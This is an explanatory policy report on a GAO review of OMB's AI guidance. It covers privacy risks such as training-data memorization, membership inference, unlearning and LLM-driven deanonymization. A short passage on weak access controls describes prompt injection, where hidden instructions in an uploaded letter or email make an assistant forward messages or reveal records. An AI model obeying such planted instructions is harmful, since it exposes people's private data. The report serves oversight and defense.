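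Good guidance can also fail in practice. GAO cautions that funding and resources could affect how well agencies carry out OMB's guidance. Workforce skills are one of the two challenges that GAO rated as fully addressed by the guidance, but in July 2025 it had reported that six agencies were struggling to attract and develop people with generative AI expertise.

GAO did not look further, perhaps partly because agencies had until December 29, 2025, only weeks before its cutoff, to update their internal policies. Reading a sample of those policies would have tested GAO's prediction directly. If most agencies had already identified risks such as re-identification on their own, the lack of examples from OMB would matter less.

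## What are the ten privacy risks, and how does AI create them?

AI creates privacy risks in two main ways. A model can retain traces of its training records and later reveal them. AI can also combine scattered information to infer facts about a person that no single record contains. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that both can happen. Combining data currently looks like the more practical threat. Attempts to extract a chosen person's details from a model usually fail, while language models can identify some authors of anonymous text for a few dollars each.

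GAO drew its ten risks from the comments of its expert panel. Most of them existed in some form before AI.

| Risk | What it means | What was already possible without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data persistence | Personal data can be hard to remove once it has gone into an AI system | Backups and copies outlived deleted records |
| Data re-identification | AI can match "anonymous" records with other datasets and find out whom they describe | Analysts matched datasets on details such as birth date and ZIP code |
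| Generation of deceptive or inaccurate outputs | AI can produce falsehoods or fake images that harm people, on purpose or by mistake | Files contained errors, and people forged documents and photographs |
| Improper disclosure | AI can infer a sensitive fact from data that doesn't state it | Statisticians predicted traits such as credit risk |
| Increased accessibility to sensitive information | More people than intended, such as data brokers, can get at sensitive information | Brokers bought and sold personal files |
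| Invasion of privacy from data aggregation | AI can assemble separate facts about a person into a revealing profile | Investigators compiled dossiers by hand |
| Lack of security over data | Poor storage and data practices for AI can lead to breaches | Hackers and careless employees exposed databases |
| Lack of transparency related to data use | Organizations may use people's data in AI without telling them or giving them control | Organizations shared and reused files without telling people |
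| Lack of transparency in AI model algorithmic decision-making | People may not know how a model uses their data to reach a decision | Lenders kept their scoring formulas secret |
| Secondary use of data | Data collected for one purpose ends up serving another | Agencies reused files, but had to design each new use |

Several of these risks overlap. For example, re-identification, improper disclosure and aggregation all involve learning something new from existing data. A single misuse of a dataset could involve half of the ten risks.

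GAO did not measure any of the ten risks. Outside experiments support five of them: persistence, re-identification, inaccurate outputs, improper disclosure and aggregation. The evidence for weak security comes from demonstrated attacks and reported incidents. The evidence for wider access, secondary use and the two kinds of missing transparency is mainly the panel's judgment. The experiments used public, synthetic or hospital data, and none tested a federal agency's system.

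### How training leaves traces of individual records

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text. For each passage, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual text, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual text more likely.

Suppose a model's training text includes the sentence "Call Dana Whitlock at 555-0142." The word "at" fits a pattern found in millions of other sentences, so the model can learn to predict it without storing anything about Whitlock. No general pattern predicts the last four digits, and a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Training can improve those odds only by making those digits more likely after that name. Researchers call this memorization, and it amounts to storing a fact about one person.

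In a March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) cites research showing that a model must memorize parts of its training data to come close to the best possible accuracy on some tasks. The taxonomy sorts privacy attacks by what the attacker learns. Data reconstruction and extraction recover the contents of records. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. Property inference reveals facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of borrowers who are in default. Model extraction copies the model itself. It mainly threatens the owner's trade secrets, but it can also make the other attacks easier.

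A model can memorize facts about individuals, such as phone numbers, but nobody can list them by inspecting the model, so researchers have to prompt it to find out what it has memorized. The owner of an ordinary database, by contrast, can list the facts it stores about individuals and decide who sees each one.

### Can people extract the records?

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a successful attack on GPT-J-6B, an older model with six billion parameters. Researchers prompted it 5,000 times with only a blank email header, which had empty "From," "To" and "Subject" lines. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses that appear in the Enron emails, a collection of corporate mail that was part of the model's training data. The attack required no special access, but the attacker could not choose whose address came out.

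Extracting a particular person's information is harder. In a much larger test, *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that earlier research had exaggerated the danger. They point out that the prompt itself can reveal the answer. If it mentions Maria Lopez of example.org, a model can guess maria.lopez@example.org without ever having seen that address.

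The researchers tested three models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, using email addresses and phone numbers from the models' public training data. Each prompt was the text just before the address or number. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. In those cases, the prompt already contained most of the answer. For instance, many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers counted only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

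The two results are compatible. Luo and colleagues' explanation doesn't fully account for the Enron addresses, because a blank header contains no name to build an address from. A model could still produce some real addresses by combining common names with the company's usual format. The same addresses also recur in many Enron headers, and earlier research that Luo and colleagues cite found that models memorize repeated text more. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from models that anyone can download. A borrower's phone number that appears on one web page is much harder to extract than a book. Still, the models in the 32-language test are small by current standards, and larger models tend to memorize more.

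Agencies face a more specific version of this risk if they fine-tune a model, or train an existing model further on their own records. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes models fine-tuned on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital to write follow-up plans for patients. The researchers then gave the models the text that preceded a patient's name and checked whether they produced the right name. This simulates an attacker who has a copy of the records with the names removed.

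The models rarely recovered exact names. A version of Meta's Llama with one billion parameters produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. When the researchers also supplied the first letter, it gave 25 correct answers before fine-tuning and 91 after, but those 91 included only 15 different names. Without the first letter, the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, recovered 51 names before fine-tuning and 40 after. A model that never trained on the hospital's files can still guess common names correctly, so the raw counts overstate how much came from the records.

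The risk remains, however. For a three-billion-parameter model, Szep and colleagues also counted every output that matched the name of any patient in the dataset, even if it was the wrong patient for that passage. Fine-tuning raised this count from 945 to 4,803. How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it, so an agency cannot reliably identify the vulnerable people by counting names. The researchers regard what their method extracted as a rough lower limit on what more elaborate prompts could extract.

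### Finding out who was in the training data

The fact that a person's record was in a model's training data can itself be sensitive. If an agency trains a model only on the records of patients with a rare disease, anyone who can show that a neighbor's record was in the training data learns the neighbor's diagnosis.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a record. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.61. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so an unusually low loss suggests that a record was in the training data. Some text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it, so stronger attacks train many reference models, some with the record and some without, and check which group the target model resembles.

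In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest such attacks on models with up to one billion parameters. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, far more than an ordinary attacker could afford. They report the results as AUC, the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen one from outside the training data. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

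When the models saw each record once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC never reached 0.7. Repetition made the attack stronger. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.62 after a single pass through the data to 0.744 when the researchers halved the dataset and went through it twice. They found no correlation between membership inference and extraction, so an agency that tests its model against one attack learns little about the other.

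Fine-tuned models appear somewhat more exposed. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on Asclepius, a set of synthetic clinical notes, and reports an AUC of 0.74 for a model with eight billion parameters and 0.77 for one with 70 billion. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of people outside the training data, the attack on the smaller model correctly flags about 12% of the people in it.

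The attack is a poor way to search a population, but it could confirm a suspicion the attacker already has. Suppose a benefits agency has 100,000 clients and trains a model on the 1,000 who have a certain disease. The attack would flag about 124 of those 1,000 but also 990 of the other 99,000, so only 11% of the people it flags would have the disease. If the attacker already thought there was an even chance that a particular client was in the training data, a flag would raise the probability to about 93%.

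NIST traces membership inference to earlier work on genomic data, in which researchers could tell whether a person's DNA had contributed to published totals. With AI, an agency can create the same exposure by letting people query a model, even if it publishes no statistics.

### Why removing a record is difficult

An agency that deletes a borrower's row from a database may also have to find backups and copies, but it knows what to look for. A trained model contains no such row. The borrower's record slightly influenced many parameters, which other people's records also influenced.

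The reliable solution is to remove the record and train the model again, either from scratch or from a saved version that predates the record. NIST calls this exact unlearning. Doing this for each request takes so much computing time that *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes it as often impractical. Approximate methods instead adjust the existing model until it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the record. They need less computing time but offer weaker guarantees.

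Later training can also reverse approximate removal. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that a model made to "forget" selected content tended to recover it after being fine-tuned on harmless data that did not include that content. An agency could therefore honor a deletion request, pass a test that shows the data is gone, and restore it months later with a routine update. The experiments support GAO's description of persistence as a risk, although they do not show how often a person's deleted details would reappear in practice.

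### False statements about real people

A language model produces likely text whether or not it has stored a relevant fact. According to *On the Privacy of LLMs*, if a prompt stops where an email address should come, a model will nearly always supply a plausible one, even if no such address exists. A model can also invent facts about people. A caseworker who asks a chat assistant to summarize a borrower's file could receive a fluent summary that includes a default that never occurred.

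Models can also attribute real information to the wrong person. Some models, when asked, repeat email addresses from earlier in a conversation, and NIST notes that they may attribute them to the wrong owner. Government files have always contained errors, but a wrong database entry stays in one place, where the person it describes can find it and ask for a correction. A model may generate a falsehood for one user and not the next, leaving no record to correct unless someone saves the output.

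GAO also includes deliberate deception in this risk. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, found that AI makes it possible to create high-quality deepfakes and phishing messages that trick people into giving up information. Fraudsters did this before AI, but a convincing fake took more skill.

### Weak access controls

A model can reveal a record that was never in its training data. Many chat systems search a collection of documents for each question and add the relevant passages to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. If an agency connects such a system to its case files, the user could see anything the system retrieves.

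According to NIST, users can sometimes get a chat system to print database rows, or text from a document it was only supposed to summarize, just by asking. A conventional database normally checks permissions before it returns a record. A chat system does this only if its designers limit what it retrieves for each user. Instructing the model to keep the data secret is a much weaker safeguard.

Outsiders can exploit these systems without logging in. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a document or email that the model will read. NIST describes a demonstration in which an attacker could make an email assistant forward messages to them. In a benefits office, a letter uploaded by an applicant could contain the hidden instruction.

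There is little evidence on how often such breaches occur. GAO cites an IBM finding that several organizations had experienced an AI-related breach, but the finding doesn't include a rate. In one incident from GAO's November report, an attacker with little skill used stolen passwords and several commercial AI services to break into devices in February 2026. The devices had weak passwords and no second login step, which are old weaknesses that AI helped the attacker exploit widely.

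### Re-identification before AI

The second group of risks arises regardless of what a model has memorized. For example, if an agency releases health records without names but with each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex, anyone with a list that includes those details and names can try to match the names to the records.

The United States has about 33,000 ZIP codes. Eighty years of birth dates gives 80 × 365 = 29,200 possibilities, and the records distinguish two sexes. Multiplying them gives the number of possible combinations, or cells:

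33,000 × 29,200 × 2 ≈ 1.93 billion

About 330 million people are spread across these cells, an average of 0.17 per cell. If people were assigned to cells uniformly at random, the chance that a given person had a cell to themselves would be about e^(−0.17), or 84%.

This overstates how many people are unique, because some ZIP codes are far more crowded than others, and each has 58,400 cells regardless of its population. Suppose two ZIP codes have 20,000 residents between them. If each has 10,000, about 84% of the residents are unique. If one has 1,000 and the other 19,000, the share is 98% in the small one and 72% in the large one, or 74% overall. Ages also cluster. Around a university, thousands of residents may have been born within the same five years.

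The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that the three details uniquely identify 87% of the US population (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026). This is the best-known measured figure, and it is higher than the simple calculation suggests. Sweeney used the 1990 census, when the population was smaller, but crowding should still have produced a lower number. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) and found 63%, which fits the arithmetic better.

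Even the lower figure covers most Americans. But to identify someone who is unique in a dataset, an attacker still needs a second dataset that contains the person's name and the same details.

### Identifying people from what they write

Older matching methods worked best on data arranged in columns, but language models can use ordinary prose. For example, a borrower's complaint might give no name or birth date but mention a nursing degree, a move to Tulsa, twins and a college that closed. An investigator could search for someone who fits those details, but few people would spend hours on one complaint.

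Lermen and colleagues tested how well AI can do this work. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing the links, names and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web. It correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

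In a second experiment, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set so that 99% of its answers were correct, their method found 45.1% of the matches. An older technique, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their résumé, and so are not trying to hide, are easier to identify than most users. They also tested the agent on interviews that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. From 125 interviews with scientists, they selected 33 in which the scientist discussed past research. By the researchers' own judgment, the agent identified nine of these scientists, and it apparently got two others wrong.

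*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews in the same collection, most of them with people in ordinary occupations, and verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true rate could be higher, because the collection has no answer key and the researchers counted only matches they could confirm. They also ran at least part of this test with a small model.

To get around the missing answer key, Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. The five best setups identified 47% to 48% of these people. With web search turned off, three models identified 15% to 28%, using information retained from training. So memorization can help identify someone even when an extraction attack on that person's address would fail.

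Removing names offered limited protection. Wen and Li used standard software to mask the names in 143 interviews whose speakers at least one model had already identified. At least one of twelve setups still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. That percentage applies only to people whom AI could already identify, but it shows that details such as a job description, a project and a date can still identify someone after names are removed.

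The rates of 3.4% and 48% differ mainly because the researchers tested different groups of people. Most people who receive federal benefits probably have less about them online than someone who invites questions from strangers on Reddit, so 3.4% seems the better guide for them. If that rate held for case notes, which nobody has tested, an agency that released notes on a million people would still make 34,000 of them identifiable.

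Wrong matches can also hurt people. In some of Wen and Li's tests, the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else. In 81.6% of those cases, it named a specific wrong person. An official who trusted such a match could attach one person's medical history or complaint to another.

### Inference and aggregation

Improper disclosure, as GAO uses the term, can occur when an agency already knows whose file it has and uses AI to infer something the person never told it.

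Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, studied this with a model that predicts the next entries in a patient's medical record. They gave it part of a record, without the entries directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and generated many possible continuations. They flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

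Given only a patient's age, the model produced no flags. Given the first 50 entries, it flagged 202 patients for sensitive mental health conditions. About 72% of the flags were correct, but they covered only 11% of the patients who had such a condition. A membership inference test on the same model found no statistically significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data.

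Some correct predictions came from medical patterns rather than memory. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient whose record showed a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is common in people with HIV. In a more troubling case, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations for a 48-year-old whose record showed little except a history of falls.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested whether a model had memorized individual patients by changing details such as the patient's age. A prediction that holds for people of similar ages probably reflects a general pattern, while one that disappears after a small change suggests that the model memorized an individual. They recommend extra care with patients over 85 and those with rare diagnoses, who are easier to identify if their data leaks.

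It makes little difference to the patient whether a correct prediction of HIV comes from the patient's own record or from other people's, because a supervisor who reads it learns the same secret. The source does affect the remedy. Removing the patient's record from the training data could stop the model from reproducing it but would not stop an inference based on everyone else's records.

Long before AI, people could combine harmless facts to reveal secrets. Suppose a college reports that 20 borrowers owe an average of $30,000. One leaves, and the college reports that the remaining 19 owe an average of $29,000. The totals are $600,000 and $551,000, so the person who left owed $49,000. Larger sets of statistics allow more complex calculations of this kind. The Census Bureau studied this danger on a large scale, and according to NIST, that work led it to use differential privacy in the 2020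 census.

AI adds the ability to combine facts that do not come in matching columns. In another experiment by Lermen and colleagues, the only clues were the films that people had discussed in different Reddit communities. One opinion about a film reveals almost nothing, but several together can identify a user. With the method again set so that 90% of its answers were correct, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

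GAO's main example of aggregation is China's social credit system. Citing widespread reporting, GAO says the system uses AI to build profiles from sources such as cameras, financial documents and health records. The example shows what the experts fear from a government with few limits, but it is not evidence about how US agencies combine data.

### Reuse, wider access and decisions people cannot see

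To reuse old data for a new purpose, an agency used to have to define a question, write a program and often negotiate for the data. A general-purpose model makes this easier because an employee can ask new questions about old files in plain English. Training also tends to use whole records. In the German hospital experiment, the follow-up plans did not require patients' names, but the names were in the input and some became easier to extract.

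The panel's examples of secondary use come from health care. Hospitals collect data to treat patients, and someone later uses it to train a model for another application. The experts also warned that AI could re-identify DNA samples donated for one purpose and use them to predict, for example, criminal behavior. GAO cites no case of an agency doing this. The warning is plausible because each step is technically possible, but nobody has measured how often agencies reuse data in such ways or how well the predictions would work.

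The argument that AI lets more people identify individuals from their data rests mostly on cost. Lermen and colleagues argue that their system relies on clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but makes the investigation cheap. At $4 a person, someone could try to identify 10,000 people for $40,000. A company that runs a model can refuse such requests, but two of the five best setups in Wen and Li's tests used models that anyone can download and run without a company's oversight. Data brokers and foreign governments, two of the groups that worried GAO's experts, could already buy or steal personal data, and AI could help them learn more from it.

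People can object to a use of their data only if they know about it. This was already true of paper files, but AI makes the problem harder, mainly because data can serve so many purposes after it is collected. A borrower who fills out a loan form might expect the department to check the family's income, but would have less reason to expect that their payment history will help train a model to detect fraud in another program.

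The same borrower may not be able to find out how a model reached a decision about them. Lenders kept scoring formulas secret before AI, but someone with access to a simple formula could see that a missed payment lowered the score by 40 points. A large neural network uses millions or billions of parameters, and even its developers may struggle to say which facts mattered. This becomes a privacy problem when the model effectively relies on something the person never disclosed. For example, a fraud model could treat a pattern of pharmacy payments as suspicious and penalize people with a particular illness, even though no one at the agency decided to consider their health.

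## Where does the guidance stop short?

The biggest gap in OMB's AI guidance concerns personal data inside AI systems. OMB defines AI risk in terms of agency decisions and leaves the data that trains or enters a model to general privacy policies, most of which predate current AI. Across the ten challenges, OMB tells agencies to test, buy and staff AI carefully but rarely explains how to protect personal data in the process. GAO rated OMB generously in several cases, including the two it rated "fully addressed."

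### How OMB defines AI risk

In section 7 of M-25-21, OMB defines "risks from the use of AI" as risks to the "efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, or lawfulness" of an agency's decision or action when AI helped to inform, influence, decide or carry it out. The definition applies even if a human makes the final decision or nobody notices that AI played a part. OMB lists seven factors that can create such risks, including inaccurate outputs, discriminatory outputs and deliberate attempts to fool the AI.

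OMB ends the section by excluding some AI risks from the definition, such as risks to "the privacy, security, and confidentiality of the data used to train AI" or entered into a model.

Suppose a disability agency's model reads claimants' medical notes. The definition applies if the model misreads a note and the agency denies the claim as a result. It doesn't cover a leak in which another user gets the model to repeat the note, because no decision has gone wrong. If the model infers from a history of falls that a claimant drinks heavily, the definition applies when the agency acts on that inference, but probably not when a curious employee reads it.

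The definition clearly covers only two of GAO's ten privacy risks, inaccurate outputs and opaque decisions. One of OMB's seven factors concerns AI that an agency repurposes, which sounds like secondary use but doesn't cover repurposed data.

GAO paraphrases the exclusion loosely. It reports that OMB's list of factors leaves out some risks, "such as risks related to privacy, among other things." OMB's sentence is about the definition, not the list, and it excludes only the privacy of training and input data. GAO's wording could suggest that OMB excluded privacy altogether, although OMB counts effects on privacy when it decides whether AI is high-impact. GAO's main finding still holds, because OMB gives agencies no list of privacy risks to consider.

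The exclusion also predates the Trump administration. OMB made the same exclusion in M-24-10, in an almost identical closing sentence. It explained that the memo addressed a subset of AI risks and left out issues that are "present regardless of whether AI is used versus any other software." It named privacy among the subjects that more general policies cover.

That reasoning works for an unlocked filing system, which is equally dangerous with or without AI, but less well for a model that memorizes a patient's name. Unlike ordinary software, such a model retains records in a form that nobody can list or cleanly delete. M-24-10 partly made up for this by referring agencies to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but M-25-21 refers to neither.

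OMB's current text is also inconsistent about what "risks from the use of AI" covers. The part of M-25-21 on agency AI strategies requires plans for managing these risks, including threats to information security and privacy. Under section 7, however, the same phrase excludes the security and privacy of training and input data. An official writing a strategy therefore can't tell from the memorandum whether the strategy has to address the risk of a model leaking its training records.

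### Do general privacy policies fill the gap?

OMB has not responded to GAO's criticism, but its best defense is in M-25-21. The memorandum covers only AI and states that agencies must still comply with the law and with OMB's broader policies. The Federal Privacy Council's list of OMB guidance includes M-25-21 and several of those broader memoranda.

Those policies still apply when an agency trains a model on borrowers' files. Under Circular A-130, the agency must minimize the personal information it holds. It must also carry out a privacy impact assessment (PIA) where the law requires one and respect the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure. If OMB repeated these duties in every memorandum on a new technology, agencies could end up with several slightly different versions of the same rule.

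OMB has described re-identification, one of the risks on GAO's list. OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), or M-25-05, defines the "mosaic effect" as the risk that a harmless-looking dataset will compromise privacy or another protected interest when someone combines it with other information. Before an agency discloses data that might identify people, it must consider what else is publicly available, "in any medium and from any source." GAO assessed M-25-05 as one of five documents, but it based its finding about risks only on OMB's AI guidance and did not mention this passage.

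The passage is of limited help to OMB because it applies when an agency plans to release data, not when an employee enters case files into a model or uses AI to combine datasets inside the government. M-25-05 is also mainly about structured data, such as tables and databases, but language models can identify people from ordinary prose.

GAO responds to the argument from general policy by saying that existing standards deal with traditional software, while the risks of AI are "in many ways unique" and agencies may not know them. Its examples are weak support because they concern reliability more than privacy. Citing NIST, GAO notes that training data can change over time in ways that affect how a system works, and that failures in complex systems are hard to detect.

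The experiments on memorization and unlearning support GAO's case better than its own examples do. An official who has read Circular A-130 knows to delete data the agency no longer needs, but may not know that deleting a file doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The duty already exists in such cases, but the official doesn't know enough to see that it applies. OMB could provide that knowledge with a short list of examples.

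### The two "fully addressed" challenges

GAO gave its top rating to OMB's guidance on workforce skills and identified nothing missing. OMB says federal employees have a responsibility to maintain at least a basic knowledge of how to use AI responsibly. It "strongly encourage[s]" agencies to recruit, develop and keep technical talent, and says they should use existing training and develop more where needed. GAO also credits the AI Training Act, a 2022 law that requires OMB to train the government's purchasing staff on AI, including its privacy risks.

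The rating is hard to defend. The challenge GAO describes is that agencies struggle to find or train people who know enough about both AI and privacy. OMB's workforce section doesn't mention privacy. The nearest link is in the definitions, which include privacy officials among the "AI-enabling" staff whose technical skills agencies should strengthen. M-24-10 left them off the equivalent list, so this is a small improvement, though GAO doesn't cite it. The AI Training Act is a statute and covers only one part of the workforce.

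Encouraging agencies to hire also does little to remove the obstacles to hiring. GAO has blamed uncompetitive pay and a slow federal hiring process for the shortage of AI experts, and its panel said agencies may need money to recruit people with AI and privacy skills. OMB can request that money in the president's budget, but a memorandum that tells agencies to prioritize hiring doesn't provide any.

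GAO applied a stricter standard to OMB's guidance on software. OMB tells agencies to give AI developers the software they need, and GAO rated that "partially addressed" because OMB names no tools for protecting privacy. By the same standard, OMB's advice to hire technical staff should also be rated "partially addressed," because it doesn't ask for privacy expertise.

GAO gave its other top rating to scalability, the difficulty of making privacy protections work across many datasets and situations. OMB says agencies "should" accelerate and scale AI adoption by funding areas that include privacy. It also says they must "strive" to scale their existing tools and processes for AI governance, which would avoid new bureaucracy. GAO omits the word "governance" when describing this second passage, although the word supports the rating because governance can include privacy reviews. GAO also doesn't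 cite another helpful passage, in which OMB tells agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. An agency could use it to extend one review to several similar tools.

None of this addresses the technical side of the problem. Software that reliably masks names in typed loan applications, for instance, may miss them in scanned letters or recorded phone calls. An agency that follows OMB's advice could fund its privacy office generously and still not know how to mask names in all three. The main passage is also a recommendation, because it says "should" and OMB uses "must" for requirements. "Partially addressed" would be more accurate here too.

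### Testing models and separating sensitive data

GAO's "partially addressed" rating is most convincing for auditing. OMB requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment. Agencies that can't see a system's code or data must use another method, such as submitting queries or giving the vendor test data and getting back the results. An agency often needs sensitive records to find out whether a model works, and testing can expose those records. GAO found that OMB doesn't explain how to keep sensitive data from leaking during such tests.

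One of these methods could cause a leak. An agency that gives a vendor real benefit claims for testing has disclosed them to another organization. In M-25-22, OMB says vendors should not have access to the data that agencies use for independent evaluations, which would reduce this risk. But OMB also says the data should be as close as possible to what the system will handle in use, which favors real records over synthetic ones, and it lets vendors do the testing themselves when that is most appropriate. Together, the two memoranda give agencies conflicting guidance and don't explain when synthetic records would be good enough.

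OMB may not yet have a method to recommend for evaluating models for sensitive information. At a conference in July 2026, Marisol Cruz Cain, the GAO director responsible for the report, said her team was waiting to see whether NIST or another agency would publish one, according to MeriTalk. OMB could still issue interim advice, such as telling agencies to test their own systems where possible.

GAO also gave a partial rating for the difficulty of separating sensitive data from the rest of a dataset or product. OMB asks large agencies to plan for data "traceability," the ability to track and audit the datasets they use for AI. GAO found no instructions on how to store data so that an agency can isolate the sensitive parts.

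The rating is fair. Traceability can show which dataset went into a model, but not which columns contain diagnoses. OMB also tells agencies to maximize appropriate data access and sharing, which makes separating sensitive data more important. However, GAO's criticism covers only the easier half of the problem. Its experts were also concerned about models and finished products that already have sensitive data mixed into them, and better storage does not help once an agency has trained its model.

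### Rules, tools and measurement

OMB has given agencies much more help with best practices for buying AI than for building it. The privacy rules in M-25-22 apply to purchases and contractors, and GAO found no equivalent rules or norms for AI that agencies develop themselves. OMB's plans for further help also focus on purchasing. OMB directed the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to set up an online repository where agencies can share tools and standard contract clauses, and it promised "playbooks" on particular kinds of AI, such as biometrics and generative AI, to support market research.

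An agency that trains its own model must follow the general privacy laws and, if the model is high-impact, assess its effects on privacy. But the AI memoranda don't specify, for example, when a development team should remove names or who may use real records in a prototype. GAO's rating is persuasive, and the gap matters because such an agency is likely to train the model on its own records.

GAO rates the guidance on technology "partially addressed," but a reviewer who asked only about privacy technology could reasonably say OMB had not addressed it. In a passage about building and running AI quickly, OMB says developers should have adequate computing power, software tools and open-source libraries. GAO reasons that this could also help agencies obtain privacy protections, but notes that OMB names no tools that protect sensitive data, such as those for differential privacy.

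OMB's guidance also proposes no measure of privacy. It encourages agencies to tie contract incentives to measures of performance and interoperability (how well systems work together), and it separately requires contracts to comply with privacy law. GAO gave partial credit for the combination. Even so, a contract could pay a vendor a bonus for processing claims faster without rewarding it for using fewer medical records.

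According to GAO, the experts said that organizations with privacy protections often can't measure how well those protections work. An agency could set a measurable limit, for instance by requiring that a standard attack identify no more than 2% of the people in a model's training data when it wrongly flags 1% of people outside it. That would not be enough, because Hayes and colleagues found that success at identifying training records did not predict success at extracting them. The experts suggested that NIST and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop standard metrics. OMB is not the obvious body to develop them, but it could then require agencies to use them.

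The last challenge in this group is the trade-off between performance and privacy. GAO credits OMB for its advice on testing AI and on writing contracts around results, which could help agencies judge the trade-off. But GAO found that OMB never discusses the trade-off itself or what agencies should consider when a privacy protection makes a system perform worse.

OMB's guidance offers no method for deciding whether catching more fraud justifies processing more personal data. Suppose the disability agency receives 100,000 claims a year, and its fraud model catches 800 fraudulent claims with access to medical notes and 760 without. The agency would be processing the notes of 2,500 claimants for each additional fraud it finds. That might be worthwhile if each fraud costs a great deal and few people ever see the notes.

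OMB does say that agency policies should favor models built with less data where possible. This passage supports the partial rating, but GAO doesn't mention it in this context. M-24-10 went further in one respect. In it, OMB told agencies not to use rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI unless the expected benefits meaningfully outweighed the potential risks. M-25-21 still requires agencies to assess benefits and privacy effects, but it has no such test for comparing them.

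### What the public learns

GAO rated public AI literacy as partially addressed. The experts worried that people don't understand AI well enough to know what they are consenting to. OMB requires large agencies to publish AI strategies and says these should be understandable and transparent about how AI investments benefit the American people. But GAO found that OMB doesn't explicitly require the strategies to describe AI's limits and privacy risks, and doesn't explain how agencies can make sure people understand what they agree to.

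A strategy that explains only the benefits of AI would do little for informed consent. GAO could have better supported its rating by citing OMB's rules on pilot programs, which require that, when possible, people who may interact with the AI be able to opt in and out "with sufficient notice to make an informed decision." This is the closest M-25-21 comes to what the panel wanted, but it applies only to pilots.

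Better explanations would also have limited value where people have no real choice. A person who needs disability benefits has to give the agency medical records, and the Privacy Act allows many later uses without consent. An explanation can help that person notice and contest a mistake, but it doesn't let them refuse the use of their records.

OMB addresses transparency about agencies' use of sensitive data by requiring the strategies to explain how agencies will manage risks, including privacy risks. GAO found that OMB doesn't explain how to conduct PIAs so that they take AI risks into account. The criticism is sound because a strategy covers a whole department, while the public can learn from a PIA what a particular system does with their information. M-25-21 says an AI impact assessment should refer to relevant PIAs, but it doesn't say what those PIAs should include about AI.

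In this part of its review, GAO doesn't mention OMB's most direct transparency measure, which requires most agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. Borrowers can learn from an inventory that a department uses a model to detect fraud, though it may not show which of their records the model uses. Counting the inventories would have strengthened the case for partial credit, but it wouldn't have closed the gap in the PIAs.

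### The two recommendations

In its first recommendation, GAO asks the director of OMB to "specify examples of known privacy-related risks" for agencies to consider when they update their AI policies. This is a modest request, because OMB could meet it by adapting GAO's table of ten risks, without creating any new duties.

In its second recommendation, GAO asks OMB to issue guidance or facilitate more information sharing on eight subjects, one for each partial rating.

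| Partially addressed challenge | What GAO asks OMB to cover |
|---|---|
| Auditing models with sensitive information | How to consider privacy when evaluating and auditing such models |
| Separating sensitive data | Ways to store data so that agencies can separate the sensitive parts |
| Lack of best practices | Clear rules, norms and best practices on privacy for AI that agencies build themselves |
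| Lack of metrics and incentives | Metrics for assessing AI's effects on privacy |
| Lack of public AI literacy | Steps to ensure that people who interact with AI understand what they consent to |
| Lack of technology | Tools that protect sensitive data |
| Lack of transparency about data use | How to include AI in PIAs, identify its risks and tell the public how it involves their personal information |
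| Trade-offs between performance and privacy | Trade-offs that agencies can consider |

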